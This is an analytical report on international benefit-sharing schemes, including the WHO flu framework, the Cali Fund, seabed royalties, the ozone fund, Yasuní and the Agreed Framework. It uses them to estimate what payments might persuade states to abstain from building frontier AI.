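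The yearly payment is voluntary, but most manufacturers make it. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total collected at $350 million, about nine-tenths of what would have been due at $28 million a year from 2012 to 2025. WHO spends the money on laboratories, disease surveillance and regulators, sets some aside for pandemic response, and pays the framework's staff. It has supported 86 countries. The head of Egypt's drug authority credits the programme with helping it become the first in Africa to meet a WHO standard for regulating both vaccines and medicines. Manufacturers may comment on WHO's spending plans, but some feel that WHO takes too little notice of their comments.

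A company outside the network that wants a sample of a potential pandemic virus must also sign a supply contract with WHO. These contracts are binding under private law, although the framework is not a treaty, as *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* explains. A vaccine maker typically promises WHO at least 10% of the vaccine it produces during a pandemic, as a donation or at an affordable price, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, which cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

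The contracts could be worth far more than the cash. If manufacturers produced 5 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, 11% would be 550 million doses. But the contracts are untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several governments stopped vaccine makers from exporting doses. WHO could enforce its contract with a company, but that would not stop a government from blocking exports.

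Companies may also be able to avoid signing the supply contract. *Navigating the policy landscape* points out that the contract covers physical virus material but not genetic sequence data, which the framework treats separately. A company with the published sequence can build the relevant part of the virus in its own laboratory without requesting a sample. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also reports doubts about WHO's bargaining power, which has proved weaker than negotiators expected. (ABS is access and benefit-sharing, the exchange of a biological resource for part of what it earns.) In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos (2026) calls the framework the world's only functioning global system of this kind for public health. She is not a neutral judge because she heads its secretariat, but the money the framework has received supports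 her claim.

### Genetic data

The Cali Fund covers genetic sequence data, which the flu contracts leave out. Researchers upload the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes to public databases, and companies use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. Many of the species come from poor countries with diverse wildlife, and those countries get nothing from the sales. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity created the fund in November 2024 at a conference in Cali, Colombia, and it opened in February 2025.

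The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) sets out who should pay. A company counts as large enough if it exceeds at least two of these thresholds, averaged over three years:

- assets of $20 million
- annual sales of $50 million
- annual profit of $5 million

If the company also uses genetic sequence data, directly or indirectly, it should pay 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue. Public databases and universities are not expected to pay. The rates are only indicative, and payment is a recommendation. The convention's members asked governments to encourage payment through their own laws or policies, but did not require them to.

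The text doesn't specify who chooses between profit and revenue. A company with a profit margin above 10% would pay less based on revenue, and many drug companies have margins well above that. The list of paying sectors includes AI services related to genetic data, so at least one AI developer, Alphabet, may already be expected to contribute. Its AlphaFold system uses public sequence databases to predict the shapes of proteins. If the rates apply to Alphabet's whole business, it should pay about $1.6 billion for 2025 based on profit, or about $400 million based on revenue.

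The Cali Fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. Dwyer (2025) reported in *Revealed* that it had received nothing by August 2025, five months after its launch. The first payment, announced that November, was $1,000. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* quotes a British government press release that called it a "major milestone".

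The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists every payment the fund had received by 20 October 2026. The first was $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a British company. Prozomix, also British, gave $5,000, and E-BIOM of Belgium gave $1,085, bringing the total to $7,085. Two other companies had pledged $3,571 between them. At the 1% rate, a company with $5 million in annual profit would owe $50,000 a year, about seven times what the fund had received.

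Companies have several reasons not to pay. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. No country is known to have passed, or to be considering, a law that rewards payment. Drug companies complain that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how they use genetic data. A company can also deny that it uses such data, which would be hard to disprove because anyone can download it.

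A company that pays gets a certificate that frees it from any further expectation to share money under the scheme that year. This could be valuable to companies that fear separate demands from dozens of countries. But the certificate does not stop a country from charging the company under its own law, and companies worry about paying twice. Campaigners also complained, according to the Third World Network (TWN), that the agreement setting up the fund treats payments as donations, which implies that companies owe nothing.

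Nobody is known to have received any money from the Cali Fund. At least half of the fund's money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities, and the rest mainly for developing countries. According to the fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), the fund could not afford its own secretariat in 2025, so it borrowed staff from the convention.

Countries were due to set firm rates at their next conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they approved all the major negotiating texts there. The conference president's draft on genetic data, again called *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would keep the indicative rates and set up a working group to report to the following conference, in 2028. The fund could make grants before then only if it had raised $150 million. The draft's request that countries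 explain what would give the certificates legal force is probably its most useful part.

### Minerals under the sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, agreed in 1982, has two arrangements for sharing money from minerals. One of them, Article 82, applies where a country's continental shelf (the seabed next to its land) extends more than 200 nautical miles from its coast. Countries with wide shelves wanted the right to drill there, while others, many of them landlocked, wanted national rights to stop at 200 miles. The wide-shelf countries got the drilling rights and promised in return to share some of the proceeds.

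The coastal state owes the money, though it can pass the cost on to the oil or mining company. It pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site and 1% of the value or volume of production in the sixth. The rate then rises by one percentage point a year until the twelfth year, when it reaches 7% and stays there. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt. The payments go through the International Seabed Authority, a Jamaica-based organisation with about 170 members. It must share them fairly among the treaty's members, with particular regard to the poorest and the landlocked.

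Payments on a field that produced $5 billion of oil a year for 20 years would total $4.2 billion, or 4.2% of the oil's value. Real fields usually produce most in their early years, when the rate is zero or low, so the true share would be smaller. However, basing payments on production rather than profit makes them harder to manipulate.

No state is known to have paid anything under Article 82, mainly because companies have hardly begun to produce oil or minerals beyond the 200-mile line. Bay du Nord, a planned oil project off Newfoundland, could make Canada the first to owe money, but not until the sixth year of production. The United States claims about a million square kilometres of seabed beyond the line but has not joined the convention, so it has no duty under Article 82 to share what it earns there.

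The other arrangement covers the deep seabed beyond any country's shelf, which the convention calls the common heritage of mankind. Nobody may claim it, and a company that wants to mine there needs a contract with the Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. Under the original terms, a mining company could pay either 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that, or a lower charge plus a share of its net proceeds, which could reach 70%. It also had to offer its technology for sale to the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own, and accept production limits that protected mines on land.

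President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, largely because of these terms, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified it to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. They would have had to pay for the Authority themselves, while the countries with the money and technology for deep-sea mining remained outside it.

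An agreement in July 1994 rewrote the mining terms to persuade industrial states to join. It removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the fixed schedule of payments. The Authority must now set payment rates within the range charged for mining on land. Governments no longer have to finance the Enterprise, which must begin mining through joint ventures. Groups of industrial states can block decisions in the Authority's council. Germany, France, Japan and Britain joined within a few years. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it.

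No company is known to have mined the deep seabed commercially, so it is hard to tell whether the concessions were worth making. Companies and governments with exploration contracts pay fees, but these cover the Authority's costs. Members missed their own July 2025 target for agreeing on mining rules, including royalties. If they eventually chose a royalty of 6% and one mine sold $1 billion of metal a year, the Authority would collect $60 million a year, or about $350,000 for each member. It has also considered spending such money on ocean research and training instead of dividing it up.

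A company may not need the Authority's permission. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm exploring under contracts with the Authority, applied for a permit through its American subsidiary. Most other countries consider such a permit invalid, and some might refuse to buy the metal. But if the company can sell it in the United States, the Authority's members will have given up most of their original terms without getting the largest economy to follow the rest.

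### Control over access

The flu framework has raised about 50,000 times as much as the Cali Fund. A company that wants a new flu virus usually has to get it from WHO's network, but anyone can download a genetic sequence.

| Scheme | What the payer needs | Who controls it | Collected by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu framework | Samples of new viruses | WHO's network, although published sequences offer a way round it | $350 million |
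| Cali Fund | Genetic sequences | Nobody, because public databases are open to all | $7,085 |
| Article 82 | The right to drill beyond 200 nautical miles | The coastal state, which also owes the payment | Nothing |
| Deep-sea mining | A right to mine that other countries recognise | The Seabed Authority, unless a state issues its own permits | Only fees for the Authority's costs |

WHO's control over flu samples explains why companies sign supply contracts better than it explains why they make the yearly payments. A company must sign a contract to get the samples, but WHO is not known to cut off a manufacturer merely for missing a payment. Companies probably also pay because the total is fixed and small, most of their competitors pay, and WHO knows which companies are involved. A manufacturer also has to work with the network every year, since WHO recommends which strains to put in the seasonal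 vaccine. The Cali Fund, by contrast, asks thousands of companies in different industries for a percentage of what they earn, and few of them deal with it for any other reason.

The Cali Fund could not easily gain similar control. Its founding decision supports open access, which scientists depend on, and one of the largest databases belongs to the United States, which is not a member of the biodiversity convention. Even if the databases were closed, companies would still have their existing copies.

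The seabed example shows that legal control alone is not enough to secure payments. The Authority has had a formal right to refuse permission to mine since 1994, but there has been no commercial mining to charge for, and a powerful state outside the convention can issue its own permits. Article 82 gives the fund even less control, because the coastal state decides who may drill. If a state didn't pay, other members could take it to an international tribunal, but they could not stop the drilling.

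### What a fund for AI could withhold

A fund for AI would own no chips, data or markets, so governments would have to require payment for access to something they control. Chips look like the strongest candidate. Frontier developers need enormous numbers of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. The American government has already made some chip exports conditional on payment. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for export licences.

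But that money went to the US Treasury, and other countries would find it much harder to use control over chips to charge American developers. Taiwan would have to withhold chips from the country it relies on for its defence. The Netherlands would face similar pressure, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some say over where they go. China could refuse to take part and rely more on its own chips.

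Data gives governments less leverage because developers already hold most of the public text they want, much as companies already hold copies of genetic sequences. A government could still charge for records it has never published, such as anonymised hospital data, but it could not charge very much because a developer can usually find similar records elsewhere or do without them.

Countries without frontier developers have more control over their own markets. They could require a company to pay into a common fund before selling AI services to their citizens, and give it a certificate like the Cali Fund's, except that every member country would be legally bound to accept it. Companies would have a reason to prefer this scheme because they would pay once, at a known rate, instead of facing a different levy in each country. The common rate would also make it harder for them to play governments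 off against each other.

The members would need to be large enough for companies to want their business. A developer could leave Malawi at almost no cost, but leaving the European Union, with its 450 million people, would be much harder. Refusing access would also deprive a country's own hospitals and businesses of useful tools, so governments might give in before developers did. Frontier states could threaten retaliation, as the United States did over Canada's digital tax. The scheme also would not reach developers that publish their models for anyone to download, unless they sold services in the member countries.

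The most direct control over developers is legal permission to train or release a model, which only the frontier state can grant or withhold in a developer's home territory. If the United States and China both required developers to pay into a global fund before training a large model, the companies would have little choice. But those two governments would decide the rate and the recipients. They would also be in a stronger position than the industrial states were in 1994, because they could refuse to create a treaty, whereas the industrial states had to win concessions on one that already existed.

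The flu framework is a limited guide in other ways. Flu viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers need new samples every year, whereas a developer that has trained a model can go on using it without asking again. The flu bill is also tiny by comparison, at $28 million, which Anthropic took in in less than four hours in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would probably pay a fee of that size to avoid trouble, but could afford years of lobbying and litigation to escape a large one. Indonesia, a fairly poor country, was able to start the negotiations in 2007 because the virus was spreading there and companies wanted samples. Most of the scarce inputs to AI, by contrast, are in countries that already expect to gain from it.

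## Payments meant to buy restraint: ozone, Ecuador's oil and North Korea's reactors

The funds for flu viruses, genetic data and seabed minerals are designed to charge companies for using something. Governments have also paid one another to leave something unused or unbuilt. Since 1991, rich countries have spent about $3.9 billion helping poorer ones give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and those chemicals have almost disappeared. Ecuador asked for nearly as much to leave one group of oil fields untouched, and collected less than half of one per cent of that amount. North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. It never received the reactors, and it tested a nuclear bomb four years after the deal collapsed.

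### The ozone fund

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, sprays and foam, could destroy this layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, and later to end it, with ten extra years for developing countries.

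Those countries used few CFCs, but India and China alone had nearly 40% of the world's people, many of whom would soon be able to afford a refrigerator. Both governments made clear that they would join only if they received enough money, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China.

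Rich countries contribute in proportion to their United Nations dues, and none pays more than 22% of the total. Donors and recipients each hold seven seats on the committee that approves projects. If the committee votes, a proposal needs support from two-thirds of each group, so neither side can spend the money alone.

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning what a country spends to meet its obligations beyond what it would have spent anyway. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes new equipment, patents, retraining and the early closure of a plant. It also covers higher running costs, but only for a transition period. The country should choose the most cost-effective option, and the fund takes account of any savings.

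Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $800,000 of new equipment and $100,000 of training to stop using CFCs. The new coolant costs an extra $150,000 a year and the new process saves $50,000, so running costs rise by $100,000 a year. If the fund agrees to cover two years of that increase, the total incremental cost is $1.1 million. If a company from a rich country owns a fifth of the factory, the fund leaves out that share and pays $880,000. The fund also refuses to pay for converting CFC factories built after July 1995, which removed any incentive to build one just to be paid for converting it.

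By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The payouts average about $27 million for each of the 144 countries the fund has helped, spread over 35 years. Donors agree on a new budget every three years. Each budget from 1994 to 2023 was between $450 million and $573 million, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). Because the budgets were steady, recipients could plan ahead.

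That steadiness may be ending. The fund now also pays countries to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The panel now estimates that countries will need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The other $360 million is new money, and it is less than donors have approved for any three-year period since 1993. The Ozone Secretariat calls the total adequate, and the large sum left over suggests that projects had been spending more slowly than planned. Even so, the budget covers at most 57% of the panel's estimate.

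### How members check compliance

Every country reports how much of each chemical it makes, imports and exports. If the figures show a breach, a committee of ten governments investigates and usually recommends help before punishment. In 1997 it considered the cases of Russia, Latvia and Lithuania, and the treaty's members responded mainly by supporting more aid for them.

Self-reported figures can be wrong, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after China tightened enforcement. Air measurements don't always show who is responsible, though. Emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another coolant, are still higher than countries' reports imply, and in November 2026 governments agreed only to encourage more data-sharing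 and ask for further study.

The early payments did not bring immediate cuts. Between 1986 and 1994, use of CFCs and halons (chemicals found in fire extinguishers) nearly doubled in China and almost tripled in India. This was legal, because developing countries did not have to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999 or end it until 2010. By 2026 the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

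### Trade bans and cheap substitutes

The treaty combined payments with trade restrictions. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also banned imports from those countries of refrigerators and other products containing CFCs, and threatened to ban goods made using CFCs, even if the goods did not contain them.

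This last threat mattered a great deal to South Korea, which exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989. Early estimates put its cost of switching well above what it could expect to receive from the fund, but it joined in 1992. The OECD cites South Korea as perhaps the most important example of a country that joined because of the trade measures.

But the trade measures had not been enough by themselves. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined the treaty before the 1990 meeting where the parties agreed to create the fund. The OECD considers it impossible to say how much each measure contributed, but it argues convincingly that the money brought in India and China, which left a much smaller market outside the treaty and made the trade ban more costly for the countries still outside it.

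The economist Scott Barrett similarly argues in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that compensation covered what developing countries would lose by joining, while the trade ban penalized them for staying out. He adds that the threat of a ban was credible because members themselves wanted to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

Barrett also thinks ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem. It harms every country, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. Some of the alternatives turned out to be cheaper, although American manufacturers had insisted in the 1980s that no affordable ones existed. Texas Instruments redesigned how it made circuit boards and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs. Cheaper gases for spray cans saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year.

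Cheap substitutes are probably the main reason such a modest fund was enough, but they were partly a result of the treaty. Chemical companies had far more reason to invest in replacements once governments had set a date for ending sales of the originals.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered not to drill the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini oil fields in Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon rainforest. The fields held an estimated 846 million barrels. In return, he asked other countries for at least $3.6 billion, half of the revenue Ecuador expected to lose, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Ecuador Yasuni ITT Initiative*.

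The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) opened a trust fund for the money in August 2010 to help Ecuador move away from oil. Ecuador's government, donor countries and civil society groups all had seats on its steering committee, according to UNDP's *Second Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013). Donors who gave more than $50,000 received a certificate entitling them to a refund if drilling began, and anyone could see whether it had.

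Donors could use the certificates to get their money back if Ecuador drilled, but the certificates could not prevent drilling. A later president might have preferred to drill and pay the refunds, especially if oil prices had risen.

By August 2013 the fund and a smaller national one had collected $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target (Ecuador Times (2013)). Ecuador had spent $7.3 million on the fundraising campaign. The government counted about $300 million in support, but donors had paid in very little of it. Correa ended the initiative that month, saying that the world had failed Ecuador. UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window* shows the balance of one of the fund's accounts falling from $7.7 million to $1.3 million in 2014, with almost no spending, so most of the money presumably went back to donors.

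Donors had little reason to pay. The whole world would have shared the climate benefit, so each government could hope that others would pay, and none faced a penalty for refusing. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, declined to contribute to the fund, partly because he feared that other oil producers would make the same demand. Ecuador had also kept a plan to drill, so some governments saw the offer as a threat.

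The price was a problem for Ecuador too. By 2013 Correa's government valued the oil at about $18 billion. Even the full $3.6 billion from donors would have covered only a fifth of that.

Ecuador began pumping oil from the fields in 2016. Campaigners kept pressing for a referendum, and on 20 August 2023 about 59% of voters chose to leave the remaining oil in the ground. Nobody had offered to pay them, and the state oil company had warned that stopping would cost $13.8 billion over 20 years.

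The Constitutional Court had given the government one year to close the fields. When the year ended, the government had only begun to shut the first of more than 200 wells, and it planned to finish in 2029. In March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published a judgment in a case about indigenous groups who live in the park and avoid contact with outsiders. It ordered Ecuador to carry out the voters' decision. The vote therefore gave opponents of drilling a legal claim that the donors never had, although the government has been slow to honour it.

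### Reactors and oil for North Korea

On 21 October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Together, the two larger reactors could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

In return, North Korea would get two light-water reactors, which are less useful for making bombs, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was ready, it would also receive fuel oil to replace the energy it was giving up. According to NTI, a research organisation that works on nuclear security, it would get 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten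 to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

The International Atomic Energy Agency kept inspectors, seals and cameras at the frozen sites. It could confirm that the sites were idle, but it could not search the rest of the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, the freeze came first, and inspections to account for all of North Korea's nuclear material would come later. The agreement tied those inspections to progress on the reactors, so each construction delay also postponed the inspections.

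Both the reactors and the oil were delayed. KEDO, the international consortium set up to build the reactors, did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. It expected them to cost about $4.6 billion, most of it from South Korea and Japan. The United States paid for most of the oil, at a total cost of about $400 million, but Congress had to approve the money each year and many members disliked the deal, and shipments often arrived late.

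In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which offers another route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The terms of the freeze did not mention enrichment directly, but the agreement committed North Korea to working towards carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned it. *Agreed Framework*, an online encyclopaedia article, quotes Joel Wit, who had coordinated the deal at the State Department, as saying American officials had known of the cheating since 1998. North Korea complained about delays to the reactors and about American hostility.

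KEDO stopped the oil shipments after November 2002. Within weeks, North Korea expelled the inspectors and began restarting its reactor. KEDO had spent roughly $1.5 billion building reactors for North Korea when it abandoned construction in 2006.

The deal failed to end North Korea's weapons programme, and critics see it as a reward for blackmail that gave the country time to work in secret. But it did limit the programme for a time. For eight years North Korea produced no new plutonium at the frozen sites, and it never finished the two larger reactors. That was a considerable achievement for the $400 million that the United States spent on oil.

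### When payment bought restraint

| Condition | Ozone fund | Yasuní | Agreed Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable act | Yes, through reports and air measurements | Yes, since drilling is easy to see | Only at the sites that North Korea had declared |
| A cheap alternative | Yes, and some substitutes saved money | No other source of income on that scale | Other sources of electricity, but nothing to replace a bomb |
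| Steady payment | Yes, for more than 30 years | No | Oil often came late, and the reactors never came |
| A penalty for refusal | Loss of trade | None | Risk of sanctions or attack |
| A sum tied to the loss | Yes, the extra cost of switching | Half the expected loss at first, about a fifth by 2013 | Covered lost energy, but not lost military power |

Three cases cannot show which condition matters most, particularly since the ozone fund met all five. But a measurable act is not enough, because Yasuní failed even though its promise was one of the easiest to check. South Korea's decision to join the ozone treaty suggests that a strong penalty can make up for a payment that falls short, though a penalty is less likely to work on a country with a market as large as China's or India's.

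The size of the payment mattered less than how it compared with what the recipient gave up. In 35 years the ozone fund paid 144 countries only slightly more than Ecuador wanted for one group of oil fields. The fund could be cheap because its recipients wanted affordable refrigerators and had no particular wish to use CFCs, whereas Ecuador wanted the income from its oil. North Korea's leaders probably saw nuclear weapons as protection against attack, which fuel oil could not provide.

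It also helps if the recipient has no reason to go back on the agreement. A factory that has bought new equipment and trained its staff gains little by returning to CFCs, especially once its suppliers have stopped making them. North Korea kept its reactor and its used fuel, so it could resume plutonium production soon after the oil stopped. Yasuní's oil would have remained available to every later government.

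Paying for restraint can also encourage others to create a problem so that they can be paid to stop it. Under a separate climate scheme, companies could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, and some factories appear to have made more of the coolant whose production creates it so that they would have more HFC-23 to destroy. The ozone fund's cut-off date for new CFC factories was a simple defence against this. Donors had no similar protection against other oil producers who might copy Ecuador's offer, and a government that saw North Korea receive oil for freezing a reactor could conclude that it was worth starting to build one.

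## How large a transfer would have to be for states to abstain from frontier AI

Most countries would abstain from frontier AI without payment because they could not afford to build it. A state with a real chance of building it would want a great deal of money to abstain, and a rival of the United States such as China might refuse any sum. Several published proposals offer states a share of AI's benefits in exchange for restraint, but they give little detail on how large that share should be.

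### Proposals that trade benefits for restraint

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, says a frontier state could share the resources used to build AI (such as chips and data), access to finished models, or money. The state could require recipients to follow safety rules in return. A recipient that trusted the offer might also invest less in its own AI if it expected to gain more from sharing than from a risky race. Companies could supply some of the money, but any promise of restraint between states would have to come from their governments.

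*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a club of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share benefits with poorer members, and deny advanced chips and cloud computing to non-members. Members could still build frontier AI if it met common safety standards. Poorer members could choose among cheaper access to models, help with adapting them, computing power to run them, training, and cash. The club could exclude others effectively because the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

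The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, wants a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than some developers were already using in 2025. Training above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this agreement would put the same limits on the leading states as on everyone else. To attract other states, Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI chips for permitted uses. States that refused to join would get no chips and might face sanctions.

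Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a joint project that would use shared ownership to induce states not to develop frontier AI separately. Member governments would invest in the project, receive a return on their shares, and ban frontier training outside it. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Non-members would share in the benefits without owning part of the project.

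AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes sharing technology instead of money. In its recommended scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

Two other proposals rely more on exclusion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a similar plan, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as the ozone treaty's members restricted trade in CFCs.

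All these agreements put the duty on states, which would have to impose it on their developers. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies also made new commitments of their own as part of a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examines. But Gan finds that, in a model of three labs, the accord would not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose how much computing power it spends on making AI more capable, so a payment for restraint would need to cover that choice.

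### When a payment would be enough

A simple condition shows what the payment has to outweigh. A state abstains if

T ≥ pV − c − s − r

where:

- **T** is the transfer it receives for abstaining
- **p** is its chance of building frontier AI if it tries
- **V** is what success would be worth, beyond what it could gain by using other countries' AI
- **c** is the cost of trying
- **s** is the expected penalty, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it
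- **r** is the extra risk that its own attempt creates for itself, expressed in money

If the right-hand side is negative, the state is better off abstaining even without a payment. The table applies the condition to three imaginary states, each of which values success at five years of its national output. All sums are undiscounted totals over ten years.

| | Small state | Middle power with chips and talent | Rival frontier state |
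|---|---|---|---|
| Annual output | $50 billion | $2 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.1% | 5% | 30% |
| Value of success (V) | $250 billion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected gain (pV) | $0.25 billion | $500 billion | $30 trillion |
| Cost of trying (c) | $10 billion | $200 billion | $2 trillion |
| Expected penalty (s) | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Added risk (r) | nothing | $50 billion | $5 trillion |
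| Smallest sufficient transfer (T) | nothing | $150 billion | $22 trillion |

The small state would spend a fifth of a year's output on a one-in-a-thousand chance. Even if it valued success at $10 trillion, the attempt would not be worth the cost. Cheap land and labour would not help much because, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), most of a data centre's cost is computing equipment, whose price is similar worldwide.

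A small state could still help a foreign developer escape a limit on training by hosting its project. Suppose the developer offered $1 billion a year for a site. The state would earn $10 billion over ten years without paying for the project. If it expected a penalty of $4 billion, it would need a transfer of $6 billion to refuse.

The middle power's price depends heavily on p, its chance of success, which nobody can measure. If p were 3% instead of 5%, it would abstain without payment. At 10%, it would want $650 billion. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group expects middle powers to struggle to make credible bids for technological independence, which suggests that many are nearer the bottom of this range. But each has a reason to claim a higher chance and to spend money making the claim believable. Justen (2024) warns in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that states might speed up their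 AI programmes to be paid more for slowing them down.

A 30% chance for the rival is a guess, but not an absurd one for a country close behind the leader. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The resulting price of $22 trillion is more than the rival's annual output and about 18% of the world's.

### What existing pledges could buy

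The middle power's $150 billion is 50 times the UN's $3 billion target for its Global Fund for AI, and about one and a half times the higher estimate of what Anthropic's 5% fund was worth in early December 2026. Five such states would want $750 billion together. Dennis and colleagues mention an American partnership that pledged $100 million to expand AI access and skills in developing countries, which is less than a thousandth of what the middle power alone would need.

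Under the Windfall Clause's 2020 schedule, a company that earned 2% of world output would owe about $251 billion a year, more than enough to pay one middle power to abstain from frontier AI. The same company would need almost 88 years to pay the rival to abstain.

The states that existing funds could afford to pay are therefore mostly those with little prospect of building frontier AI. This follows partly from the condition for abstaining, since a state with a lower chance of success needs a smaller transfer. Paying these states would therefore remove few competitors from the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

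Signing up weaker states is still useful, because a global limit depends on them admitting inspectors and turning away developers seeking a haven. They may also become more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI falls by two-thirds each year. If the middle power's $200 billion were spent entirely on computing, the same attempt would cost about $7 billion three years later. If an agreement had meanwhile frozen the frontier, so that success was still worth as much, the transfer needed to make the middle power abstain would have risen from $150 billion to about $343 billion. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as training, partly to stop this fall in cost.

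### Why a rival may have no price in money

A rival might stop without payment if it took the danger seriously enough. The $5 trillion of added risk in the table represents a five-point increase in the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. If the rival's leaders instead put the cost of a disaster that might kill everyone at $1,000 trillion, an increase of 2.7 percentage points would bring their price down to zero. Roussel and colleagues similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But r includes only the danger that the rival's own attempt adds. If the United States continues, the rival faces much of the danger anyway, and stopping reduces it less.

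The harder problem is that V includes military power and independence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that a country will need its own cutting-edge AI to be a great power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes a similar point about China, whose Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to keeping power. Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to a share in stronger AI.

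Money is a poor substitute for these things. It would not protect China from an American government with far more capable weapons, and that government might be able to take the money back. The United States would also be reluctant to give about two-thirds of its annual output to its main rival, which could spend the money on its armed forces.

States have sometimes agreed to limit their arms when their rivals did the same. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. These states did not have to put a price on their security, because each was reducing the threat to the others.

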